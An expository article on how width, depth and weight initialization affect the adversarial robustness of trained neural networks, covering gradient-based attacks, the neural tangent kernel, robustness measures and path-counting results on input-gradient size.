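# Theory of how width, depth and initialization affect the robustness of trained neural networks

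## Background: adversarial examples, random starting weights and lazy training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs match the known labels on a set of examples. Trained image networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make the same network give a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example, and a network is robust to the extent that these small changes don't alter its answer. Robustness depends on the data, the training method, and choices made before training: the number of neurons in each layer (the width), the number of layers (the depth), and the random distribution from which the starting weights are drawn (the initialization). Since about 2018, researchers have tried to work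 out mathematically how width, depth and initialization affect robustness.

### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and gave the result to GoogLeNet, the winner of that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest. The change is invisible to the eye, but the network's label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" in the captioned version reprinted in a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

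The direction of each pixel's shift comes from calculus. Let x be the image, y its correct label, and the loss a number that grows as the network's output departs from y. The input gradient ∇ₓ loss lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel, and the attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which requires one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues explained its success with a linear model. If a classifier's score is the weighted sum w·x over d input coordinates, the attack can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which equals ε times d times the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows in proportion to d, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions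 cancel on average. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after an attack with ε = 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Because logistic regression is linear, this result shows that nonlinearity is not necessary for the attack to succeed, although researchers had earlier guessed that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause.

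Robustness has to be defined against a limited attacker, because a large enough perturbation can turn any image into any other. The limit is called the attack budget and is given as a set S of allowed perturbations. In image experiments, S usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε (a max-norm budget). Theorists often prefer a Euclidean budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so it is meaningful only when the attack and its budget are specified.

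### The network and its random start

Most of the theory concerns the fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron takes input from all neurons of the layer before. In notation close to that of Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, it starts from h_0 = x and computes

h_k = φ(W_k h_{k−1}) for k = 1, …, L − 1, and then f(x) = W_L h_{L−1}

Each W_k is a matrix of weights, and φ(u) = max(0, u) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, applied to each coordinate separately. The input has dimension d, each hidden layer has width m, the output has o coordinates, and the depth L is the number of weight matrices, so the network has md + (L − 2)m² + om weights. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has d = 3,072 and 50,000 training images. A network of width 1,000 and depth 4 then has about 5.1 million weights, roughly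 a hundred per image. A network with more weights than training examples is called over-parameterized, and it can usually fit every label exactly.

Networks start training with random weights because if all weights were equal, the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing, receive the same updates and remain identical. The variance of the weights matters because each neuron sums many terms. With n inputs and independent weights of mean zero and variance σ², the variance of the sum is nσ² times the mean square of the inputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore sets nσ² = 1, which keeps the signal at the same strength from layer to layer. Setting the variance to 1/n is called LeCun initialization, after Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), whose *Efficient Backprop* describes practical tricks for training networks.

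That calculation leaves out the ReLU. A ReLU sets the negative half of its inputs to zero and so halves the mean square of the signal, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They doubled the variance to 2/n to compensate. Without this correction the error compounds with depth, since a factor of β per layer becomes β^L after L layers. They calculated that in a ten-layer image network, a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 would shrink the training signal reaching the second layer to about 1/17,000 of its proper size. A 30-layer network trained successfully from their starting weights but stalled from weights of variance 1/n. A 22-layer network trained from either start, and a 14-layer network showed no clear difference in final accuracy. He and colleagues chose the variance to make deep networks trainable and did not consider robustness in the derivation.

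Zhu and colleagues compare three schemes, all Gaussian with mean zero, with these variances:

| Initialization | First layer | Middle layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/d | 1/m | 1/m |
| He | 2/d | 2/m | 2/m |
| NTK | 2/m | 2/m | 1/o |

The NTK row comes from a convergence proof by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song. For an input of length 1, this initialization keeps the expected squared length of the signal at 1 in every layer, including the output. It is easily confused with the "NTK parametrization" that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) use in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They draw all weights with variance 1 and put a factor of 1/√n in the network's formula instead. Ignoring biases, such a network starts as the same random function as one with LeCun initialization. Only the gradients with respect to the weights differ, by the factor 1/√n, and changing the learning rate compensates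 for that.

### Lazy training and the tangent kernel

Gradient descent on a deep network is hard to analyse because the output depends on the weights in a tangled way. The way round this is a first-order Taylor expansion. Collect all weights in one long vector w, with starting value w₀, and write ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Near the start,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

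The right-hand side is linear in w but still a complicated function of x. The approximation holds for any smooth model at the very start of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when the approximation still holds until training stops.

The consequences follow from the chain rule. Suppose the network has a single output and training minimizes the squared error (1/2n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² over n examples, in infinitely small steps (gradient flow). The weights then move with velocity −(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i), and the output at any point x changes at the rate

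df_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ K_t(x, x_i) (f_t(x_i) − y_i), where K_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w_t) · ∇f(x′; w_t)

K_t is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced. It measures how far a training step that corrects the output at x′ also shifts the output at x. Up to here nothing is approximate. In lazy training the gradients ∇f keep their starting values, so K_t is a constant K, and the equation becomes a linear one with an explicit solution. Let X stand for the training inputs, Y for their labels and K(X,X) for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values. For a network whose output starts at zero,

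f_t(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK(X,X)/n)) Y

The last bracket describes how far training has progressed. By time t, training has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λt/n) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of K(X,X) with eigenvalue λ, so it fits patterns with larger eigenvalues sooner. The factor K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ extends the fitted values from the training points to x. As t goes to infinity, the exponential goes to zero and the function interpolates the training data, meaning that it fits every label exactly, including any noise in the labels.

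A network can easily be made to output zero at the start of training. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, use a "mirror initialization", which subtracts one copy of the network from another with identical random weights, so that the outputs cancel at the start but the gradients do not. Without this initialization, the prediction contains a second term, which is the random starting function f_0(x) minus the part of it that training on X has removed. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derive this term in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

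Very wide networks train lazily. Jacot and colleagues proved, for smooth activation functions, that as the hidden layers widen without limit, the starting kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the weights, and that the kernel does not change during training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a fully trained, sufficiently wide ReLU network agrees with the kernel predictor. Intuitively, each weight needs to change less in a wider network because more weights contribute to the change in output. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of width m on 128 handwritten digits and found that the relative movement of the first and last weight matrices shrank like 1/√m, and that of the middle ones like 1/m.

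Hou and colleagues use a bound on the gap between the trained network and its kernel approximation that holds at all training times and for all inputs in a bounded region at once. The bound shrinks roughly like m^(−1/12), where m is the width, so making it ten times smaller would take a network about a trillion times wider. At practical widths, the bound alone is too loose to show that a network stays close to the kernel, though real networks may track it far more closely than the bound guarantees.

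Chizat and colleagues showed that the underlying cause of lazy training is scale, and that increasing width is only one way to produce it. If the output of almost any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only by an amount of order 1/α to fit the data. In a bias-free ReLU network, a larger variance in the starting weights has the same effect. For two-layer networks, the multiplier in front of the sum over m neurons determines whether training becomes lazy as m grows. With 1/√m it does, while with 1/m the neurons keep moving however many there are, a regime known as the mean-field limit. Initialization therefore helps determine the kind of training as well as its starting point.

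### Random features and feature learning

An older and simpler model makes the weights' immobility exact. Take a two-layer network f(x) = Σ a_j φ(v_j · x), freeze the random first-layer weights v_j and train only the output weights a_j. This is the random features model. It is linear in everything that moves, so the Taylor expansion involves no error, and its kernel is

Σ φ(v_j · x) φ(v_j · x′)

In the lazy regime, training the first layer as well adds a second sum to the kernel, (x · x′) Σ a_j² φ′(v_j · x) φ′(v_j · x′), where φ′ is the slope of the ReLU (0 or 1). The resulting tangent kernel is therefore richer than the kernel from training only the output layer. In both cases, the random starting weights determine the kernel before the network has seen any data, and training only chooses how to combine the available features.

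In feature learning, or non-lazy training, the weights and the tangent kernel change substantially, so the network builds features suited to the task. Chizat and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test how much this matters. A widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional image network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when a huge output scale made training lazy. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap arose because the lazy networks were poorly optimized. They fitted only 55% to 61% of their own training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to badly conditioned linear models. The paper also cites a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4%, still well below ordinary training.

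Lee and colleagues, however, trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10, and its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearized version throughout training. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may be nearly lazy. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, doubt that lazy and non-lazy training are sharply divided. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on text under lazy scaling, and the activations of the last hidden layer moved by a total length of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. The largest movement of any single neuron, averaged over the inputs, was much smaller, but it also rose with width, from 0.096 to 0.138. The experiment is therefore better evidence that whole layers move than that individual neurons stop moving as width grows.

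### Adversarial training

All the training described so far ignores the attacker. Adversarial training brings the attacker in by fitting the network to perturbed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this with the fast gradient sign method, and the error of a handwritten-digit network under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form as a min-max problem:

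minimize over w the average over (x, y) of max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ; w), y)

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimization is ordinary training on what the attack finds. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size a:

x ← Π(x + a · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)))

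If a step leaves the budget, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside it. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the attack starts at a random point inside the budget. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but when they restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their best networks in 2017 were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

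Adversarial training complicates the theory further, because the attack depends on the current weights. The training inputs X therefore change at every step, and the closed-form predictor above does not apply without modification.

Lazy training gives explicit formulas that show the effect of width, depth and starting variance. These formulas no longer apply once the weights move far from their starting values. Zhu and colleagues note that analysis of that case has mostly been limited to two-layer networks, and Hou and colleagues leave extending their own robustness results to feature learning for future work. The networks that people train to withstand attacks are of practical size and their weights move a great deal, so it is unclear how much of what theorists can prove about nearly motionless weights holds for them.

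## What the theory measures when it calls a network robust

Theorists measure the robustness of a network in several ways. Some measure how far an input must move before the predicted class changes. Others measure how steeply the output changes with the input, which is much easier to calculate for a network with random weights. The two measures often agree on which network is more robust, but multiplying a network's output by a positive constant changes the steepness without changing any prediction. Two theorems about width can therefore give different answers simply because they use different measures.

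### Flip distance and adversarial risk

Write k(x) for the class that a network predicts at the input x. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure robustness at x by the length of the shortest perturbation that changes this class:

r*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that k(x + δ) ≠ k(x)

The flip distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification of an input. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) averages it over the data distribution and calls the result class stability. Papers on random networks, among them *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), compare the flip distance with the length of the input, since a perturbation is small only in relation to the input it alters. Computing the flip distance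 exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A successful attack shows only that the flip distance is no longer than the perturbation it found.

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs on which an attack within a fixed budget ε can succeed. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of success in the literature, which compare the prediction at the perturbed input x′ with the prediction at x, with the true label of x, or with the true label of x′. The definitions agree if the network classifies x correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label, as small changes to photographs usually are. Otherwise they can give very different risks. A classifier that matched the truth everywhere would have zero risk under the last definition at any budget, even though a large enough perturbation could still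 change its prediction. For an untrained network, whose accuracy is no better than chance, only the comparison with the prediction at x is informative.

Under that comparison, the risk at budget ε is the share of inputs whose flip distance is at most ε. The risk curve therefore contains more information than the average flip distance. If every input has a flip distance of 1, an attack with budget 0.5 never succeeds. If half the inputs have a distance of 0.1 and the other half have a distance of 1.9, the average is still 1, but the same attack succeeds half the time.

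An input counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates these two conditions and calls the share of inputs that meet the second "perturbation stability". Higher stability is better, but a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable without being useful. Zhu and colleagues use the same name for an average change in output, which is larger for less robust networks.

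### The dual norm of the input gradient

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, avoid the search for the best perturbation by using the input gradient. They study adversarial damage, the average rise in the loss under attack. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation δ,

loss(x + δ) − loss(x) ≈ g · δ = Σ g_i δ_i

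Suppose the budget limits the p-norm of the perturbation, ‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p), to ε. Hölder's inequality states that g · δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, so to first order no attack can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖_q. For p greater than 1 and finite, the attacker reaches this limit by choosing

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

Substituting this into the sum confirms that the perturbation uses the whole budget and raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is its own dual, and the best attack under a Euclidean budget moves along the gradient. With a max-norm budget (p = ∞), q is 1 and the formula becomes the fast gradient sign method. With p = 1, the attacker changes only the pixel with the steepest slope.

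Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. A change of 0.01 in each of 3,072 pixel values has a Euclidean length of 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore let the p-norm budget grow as d^(1/p). If the gradient's coordinates have typical size s, its q-norm grows as d^(1/q) · s, and multiplying this by the budget gives a quantity proportional to d · s for every p. Their theorem that vulnerability at standard initializations grows with the square root of d relies on this scaling of the budget.

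The rule also connects the gradient to adversarial training. If half of the training loss comes from clean inputs and half from inputs attacked with budget ε, then to first order, training minimizes the ordinary loss plus (ε/2)‖g‖_q.

This analysis is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations. The first-order term dominated at realistic attack sizes in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, but it may not do so for every network. If the loss is flat at x but steep a short distance away, a pattern known as gradient masking, the gradient at x makes the network look more robust than it is.

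### Random and worst-case perturbations

An attacker lines the perturbation up with the gradient, which random noise almost never does. The size of the difference is easy to calculate for a linear function f(x) = w · x with d = 3,072 inputs, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 picture. The worst perturbation of length ε points along w and changes the output by ε‖w‖. A random perturbation of the same length changes it by ε‖w‖ · |u|, where u is the component of a random unit vector along w. The squares of the vector's d components add up to 1 and no direction is special, so u has mean zero and variance 1/d. In high dimensions it is nearly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. On average, then, the random perturbation has

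√(2/(πd)) = √(2/(π · 3072)) ≈ 1/69

of the effect of the worst one.

Fawzi and colleagues proved the corresponding result for flip distances. For a linear classifier, noise in a random direction must be on the order of √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the class. The same holds for a nonlinear classifier if its decision boundary is flat enough near the input. In a numerical example with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a linear classifier at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise. If the attacker can pick the best direction within a random subspace of dimension s, the factor falls to about √(d/s), which is about 10 when s is 1% of d.

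Zhu and colleagues define perturbation stability as the average length of ∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂), where x̂ is a random point in a ball of radius ε around x. They average over the data and, for lazy training, over the random weights too. For a network with one output, the calculation above shows that this equals about ε√(2/(πd)) times the average length of the gradient. The measure therefore greatly understates what an attacker can do. But the factor is the same for all networks with the same input dimension, so the measure ranks those of different width or depth just as the average gradient length would. It would mislead in a comparison between image sizes, because quadrupling the number of pixels halves the factor.

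### Average and maximum steepness

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, use the Sobolev seminorm, the root mean square length of the input gradient:

S(f) = √( E ‖∇f(x)‖² )

A perturbation of length ε can change the output at each input x by at most some amount. To first order, the square of this maximum change, averaged over x, is ε²S(f)². The measure thus takes the worst perturbation for each input but averages over inputs. Dohmatob and Bietti divide S(f)² by the same quantity for the function the network is meant to learn. A ratio of 1 means the network is as sensitive as that function.

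Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, take the worst case over inputs as well. Their measure is the global Lipschitz constant, the smallest number Λ such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Λ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable function on the whole input space, it is the greatest length that the gradient reaches anywhere. It follows that

average gradient length ≤ S(f) ≤ Λ

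with equality throughout if f is linear. Like the flip distance, Λ is NP-hard to compute for a trained network. The cheap substitute multiplies together the largest stretching factors of all the weight matrices, and Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, note that this upper bound is often too loose to give a useful guarantee.

### Why the scale of the output matters

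A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so multiplying all outputs by 10 doesn't change its predictions or flip distances. But it makes the output's gradient, its Sobolev seminorm, its Lipschitz constant and Zhu and colleagues' perturbation stability 10 times larger. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing a network by its own Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1, the same accuracy and the same robustness to attack. Temperature scaling, a common correction for over-confident networks, divides the outputs by a number T, and *LiST* (2026) notes that this also divides the Lipschitz constant by T.

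The choice of initialization raises the same problem. In the bias-free ReLU network described earlier, every He weight has √2 times the standard deviation of the corresponding LeCun weight. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so with the same random draws, the He network's initial output is 2^(L/2) times the LeCun network's, or 32 times at depth 10. Before training, the LeCun network therefore scores 32 times better on perturbation stability, even though the two networks classify every input identically.

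The gradient of the loss does not solve the problem. Suppose the network correctly classifies an input with output f = 1, and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−f)). Multiplying the network by 10 makes the output gradient 10 times longer but the loss gradient about 590 times shorter, because the loss is almost flat where the network is confident. The first-order rule then predicts that an attack would do almost no harm, although the decision boundary has not moved.

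The remedy is to compare the gradient with the output. Suppose the sign of f(x) decides between two classes. To change the class, a perturbation must bring the output from f(x) to zero, and each unit of length changes it by at most Λ, so

r*(x) ≥ |f(x)| / Λ

With more than two classes, the margin, which is the winning output minus a rival output, replaces f(x), and the margin's gradient replaces ∇f. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) sharpened the bound by taking the steepest gradient only within a ball around x, which is valid as long as the guaranteed distance does not exceed the ball's radius. For linear classifiers, this bound equals the flip distance. In the paper's experiments, the local gradient bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global ones, which makes the guaranteed distance longer by the same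 factor. The guarantee in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) is also based on the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant.

The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant can also track the flip distance across widths. von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with eight hidden layers on CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training labels. They estimated flip distances by enlarging an attack step by step until the prediction changed. The average flip distance and the average of this ratio both rose as the networks widened.

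For a random network, the gradient alone is informative if the size of the output is known. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) uses a scaling in which the output and the gradient are both of order 1 while the input has length √d. The ratio of output to gradient then suggests a flip distance of order 1, which is much smaller than the input. In regression the scale problem hardly arises, because the labels fix how large the output should be. This is one reason Bubeck and Sellke state their results for squared error and consider regression much better suited than classification to Lipschitz constants.

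### Averages or Lipschitz constants

The main argument for averages is that one steep spot can determine the Lipschitz constant even if no realistic input comes near it. Dohmatob and Bietti illustrate this with quadratic functions. Let f(x) = ½(b · x)², where b has length 1 and the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors. The gradient has length |b · x|, so S(f) is 1. Inputs typically have length about √d, and at length √d the gradient can be as long as √d, or about 55 when d is 3,072, but only if x points along b, which random inputs almost never do. Hein and Andriushchenko similarly object that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes, so its global Lipschitz constant reflects only the transition zones. Zhu and colleagues add that a worst-case number cannot describe how the output changes across a whole dataset.

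Bubeck and Sellke argue against measuring robustness by an average, because a function can fit every training label, noise included, while its average squared gradient is exponentially small in the input dimension d. One example is a function that is zero except for a narrow spike at each training point, just high enough to match the label. In high dimensions the spikes occupy a tiny share of the space, so a fresh input almost never lands on one and the average gradient is close to zero. Yet a short step from any training point takes the output from the label back to zero. The spikes make the Lipschitz constant large. Unlike an average, the Lipschitz constant also gives a guarantee for every input once the margin is known.

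The spike function is a serious objection to average measures in the study of interpolation, where theorems have to rule out exactly such functions. It matters less for claims about typical test inputs, for which the Lipschitz constant is usually far too pessimistic. For those claims, the greater weakness of average measures is scale, because one can infer little about classification from an average gradient without comparing it with the margin.

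| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip distance | Shortest change that alters the predicted class; unaffected by output scale | Whether the prediction was right; NP-hard to compute exactly |
| Adversarial risk | Share of inputs on which an attack within a stated budget succeeds | Behaviour at other budgets; depends on the definition of success |
| Dual norm of the input gradient | First-order effect of the worst perturbation at one input | Curvature and masked gradients; output scale |
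| Sobolev seminorm | Root mean square effect of the worst small perturbation over the data | Rare steep regions; output scale, unless normalized |
| Perturbation stability (Zhu and colleagues) | Average first-order effect of a random perturbation | Worst-case directions, by a factor of order √d; output scale |
| Global Lipschitz constant | Greatest steepness anywhere; with the margin, a guarantee for every input | Typical inputs; output scale; NP-hard to compute exactly |

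## Size of the input gradient at standard initializations

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the standard initialization variances, which are chosen to keep signal strength constant from layer to layer, also determine the size of the input gradient before training. Averaged over random initializations, this size depends on the number of input coordinates but not on the network's width or depth.

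### One neuron with many inputs

Take a single linear neuron f(x) = w · x with d inputs and independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/d. Its gradient is w, so each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√d and the whole gradient has a length of about 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by ε matches the signs of the weights and shifts the output by

ε Σ |w_i| ≈ ε · d · √(2/π) · (1/√d) = ε √(2d/π)

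If the pixel values have a mean square of 1, the output also has a typical size of 1. With ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the attack shifts the output by 0.44, less than half its typical size. A colour picture with 256 pixels per side has d = 196,608, and the same change per pixel shifts the output by 3.5, enough to reverse the sign of nearly every output.

Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that the shift grows in proportion to d, which is right if the average size of a weight stays fixed. At standard initializations the weights shrink as 1/√d, so the shift grows only as √d. It would stop growing only if the gradient's coordinates shrank as fast as 1/d. Drawing smaller weights would not help, because it would stall the training of a deep network and, without biases, leave every initial prediction unchanged.

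### Why width and depth cancel

For deep networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make five assumptions:

- A ReLU follows every neuron after the input and blocks its signal half the time, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and a path from input to output visits each layer at most once.
- Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron (He initialization).
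- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Two different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

He initialization satisfies the last three assumptions by design. The assumption about the ReLUs does little harm, although it looks doubtful because the weights determine which ReLUs let the signal through. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proved that, at a fixed input, replacing the ReLUs with independent coin flips gives the same distribution of stretching factors if the weights are symmetric around zero.

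By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to pixel i is a sum over paths:

∂f/∂x_i = Σ (product of the weights along the path), over all paths from pixel i that no ReLU blocks

Now square this sum and average it over the random weights. The product of two different paths averages to zero, because the paths part somewhere and the weights at that point are uncorrelated. Only the squares of single paths remain. Each step along a path contributes 2/n from the weight and ½ from the ReLU, which makes 1/n. In a fully connected network of depth L and width m, every path has one step with n = d and L − 1 steps with n = m. There are m^(L−1) paths from each pixel to the output, so

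E[(∂f/∂x_i)²] = m^(L−1) · (1/d) · (1/m)^(L−1) = 1/d

A wider or deeper network has more paths, but each contributes proportionally less. Summing over the d pixels gives the input gradient an expected squared length of 1 if a ReLU also follows the output neuron. Without that ReLU, as in the networks described earlier, the expected squared length is 2 at every width and depth.

The same cancellation works for convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer. Each path's contribution to the squared gradient is the product of the factors 1/n along it. This is also the probability that a random walk follows that path if it starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing among each neuron's n incoming connections with equal probability. The walk must end at some pixel, so the contributions add up to 1 however the neurons are connected. For each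 pixel to receive an equal share of 1/d, all pixels must also have the same pattern of connections to the output. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly, and convolutional networks meet it except near the image border.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the gradients of the class outputs, and its coordinates also have size 1/√d. Its q-norm therefore scales as d^(1/q − 1/2). By the dual-norm rule, an attack whose p-norm limit allows a fixed change to every pixel raises the loss in proportion to √d, to first order, for every p.

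One can repeat the path count for the other starting variances. For a network with one output and no final ReLU, it gives:

| Initialization | Mean squared gradient length | Mean squared output | Root mean square output divided by root mean square gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2^(1−L) | 2^(1−L) ‖x‖²/d | ‖x‖/√d |
| He | 2 | 2‖x‖²/d | ‖x‖/√d |
| NTK | d | ‖x‖² | ‖x‖/√d |

The gradient lengths differ greatly, and under LeCun initialization the gradient shrinks with depth. The output's size changes by the same factor, so the ratio in the last column does not depend on width, depth or which of the three schemes is used. This ratio is a first-order estimate of the flip distance, and it is 1/√d of the input's length, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A separate proof is needed to show that the output changes sign at about that distance.

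### Variation between random draws

The path count gives an average over random draws, and a particular network can be far from it. Hanin and Nica studied the squared length of the change that a small step in a fixed direction causes in a deep layer. Divided by its mean, this quantity has approximately a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is nearly normal. For Gaussian weights the logarithm has mean −β/2 and variance β, where

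β = 5 × (sum of 1/width over the layers)

With three hidden layers of width 1,000, β is 0.015 and the squared change usually stays within about 12% of its mean. With 50 hidden layers of width 100, β is 2.5 and the median is only 29% of the mean, because a few draws with very large gradients raise the mean. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the same law for individual entries of the input gradient, and states that β also governs how much the tangent kernel at initialization varies between draws. The claim that width and depth do not matter therefore holds only if the network is much wider than it is deep.

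A deep, narrow network typically has a smaller gradient, but this does not make it more robust. A bias-free ReLU network satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, so the size of its output is at most the gradient's length times the input's length. A small gradient at x therefore means a small output at x.

The shape of the weight distribution matters less than its variance. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that at fixed depth and large width, a broad class of non-Gaussian weight distributions with variance 2/m gives the same largest stretching factor as Gaussian weights.

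### Residual connections and average pooling

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output with a fixed weight of 1. This violates the theorem's assumption about the variance, so the theorem does not cover it, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply. Counting paths suggests that if a block adds its input to a branch that preserves the signal's strength, the mean squared gradient and the mean squared output both double.

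Average pooling, which replaces each group of *a* neighbouring values with their mean, changes the result more. Its weights are fixed at 1/*a*, smaller than the typical random weight of about 1/√*a*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that each such layer divides the gradient's length by √*a*, so pooling over 2-by-2 squares halves it. If pooling layers alone reduced an image to a single value per channel, the damage from a fixed change per pixel would no longer grow with *d*.

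The theorem was tested on CIFAR-10 with networks of six convolutional layers and a 2-by-2 reduction after every second layer. Twenty networks used average pooling, twenty used strided convolutions (which skip positions), and twenty used max pooling (which keeps the largest value). All had nearly the same accuracy. The networks with average pooling were more robust than the others, but less so than the theorem predicts, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at initialization. The gradients of the strided networks did not grow in this way.

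### Larger images after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth with √d survives training by enlarging the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying each pixel into a block. This isolates the effect of dimension, because the larger pictures contain no new information. A network that averaged each block back into one pixel would be exactly as vulnerable to a max-norm attack as a network trained on the small pictures. For each size and each strength of PGD training, they trained a network with eight convolutional layers. They kept the number of weights the same and spaced out the filters to cover the same part of the picture at every size.

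After ordinary training, the average 1-norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and the share of predictions that an attack could change rose with it. Accuracy without an attack was the same at all sizes. The networks evidently did not learn to average the copies. They included batch normalization, a rescaling of each layer's signals that the theorem does not model, so the prediction held somewhat beyond the conditions the theorem covers. However, the attack could change a pixel by only 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so the experiment tested the prediction where a first-order approximation is most likely to hold.

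PGD training weakened the dependence on d and, when strong enough, removed it. Accuracy barely dropped until about the strength at which the dependence disappeared. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every image size, as if PGD training had shrunk the images back to 32 pixels per side.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels per side, and on shrunken copies of them. After ordinary training, vulnerability again grew with the input dimension, but PGD training reached a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones.

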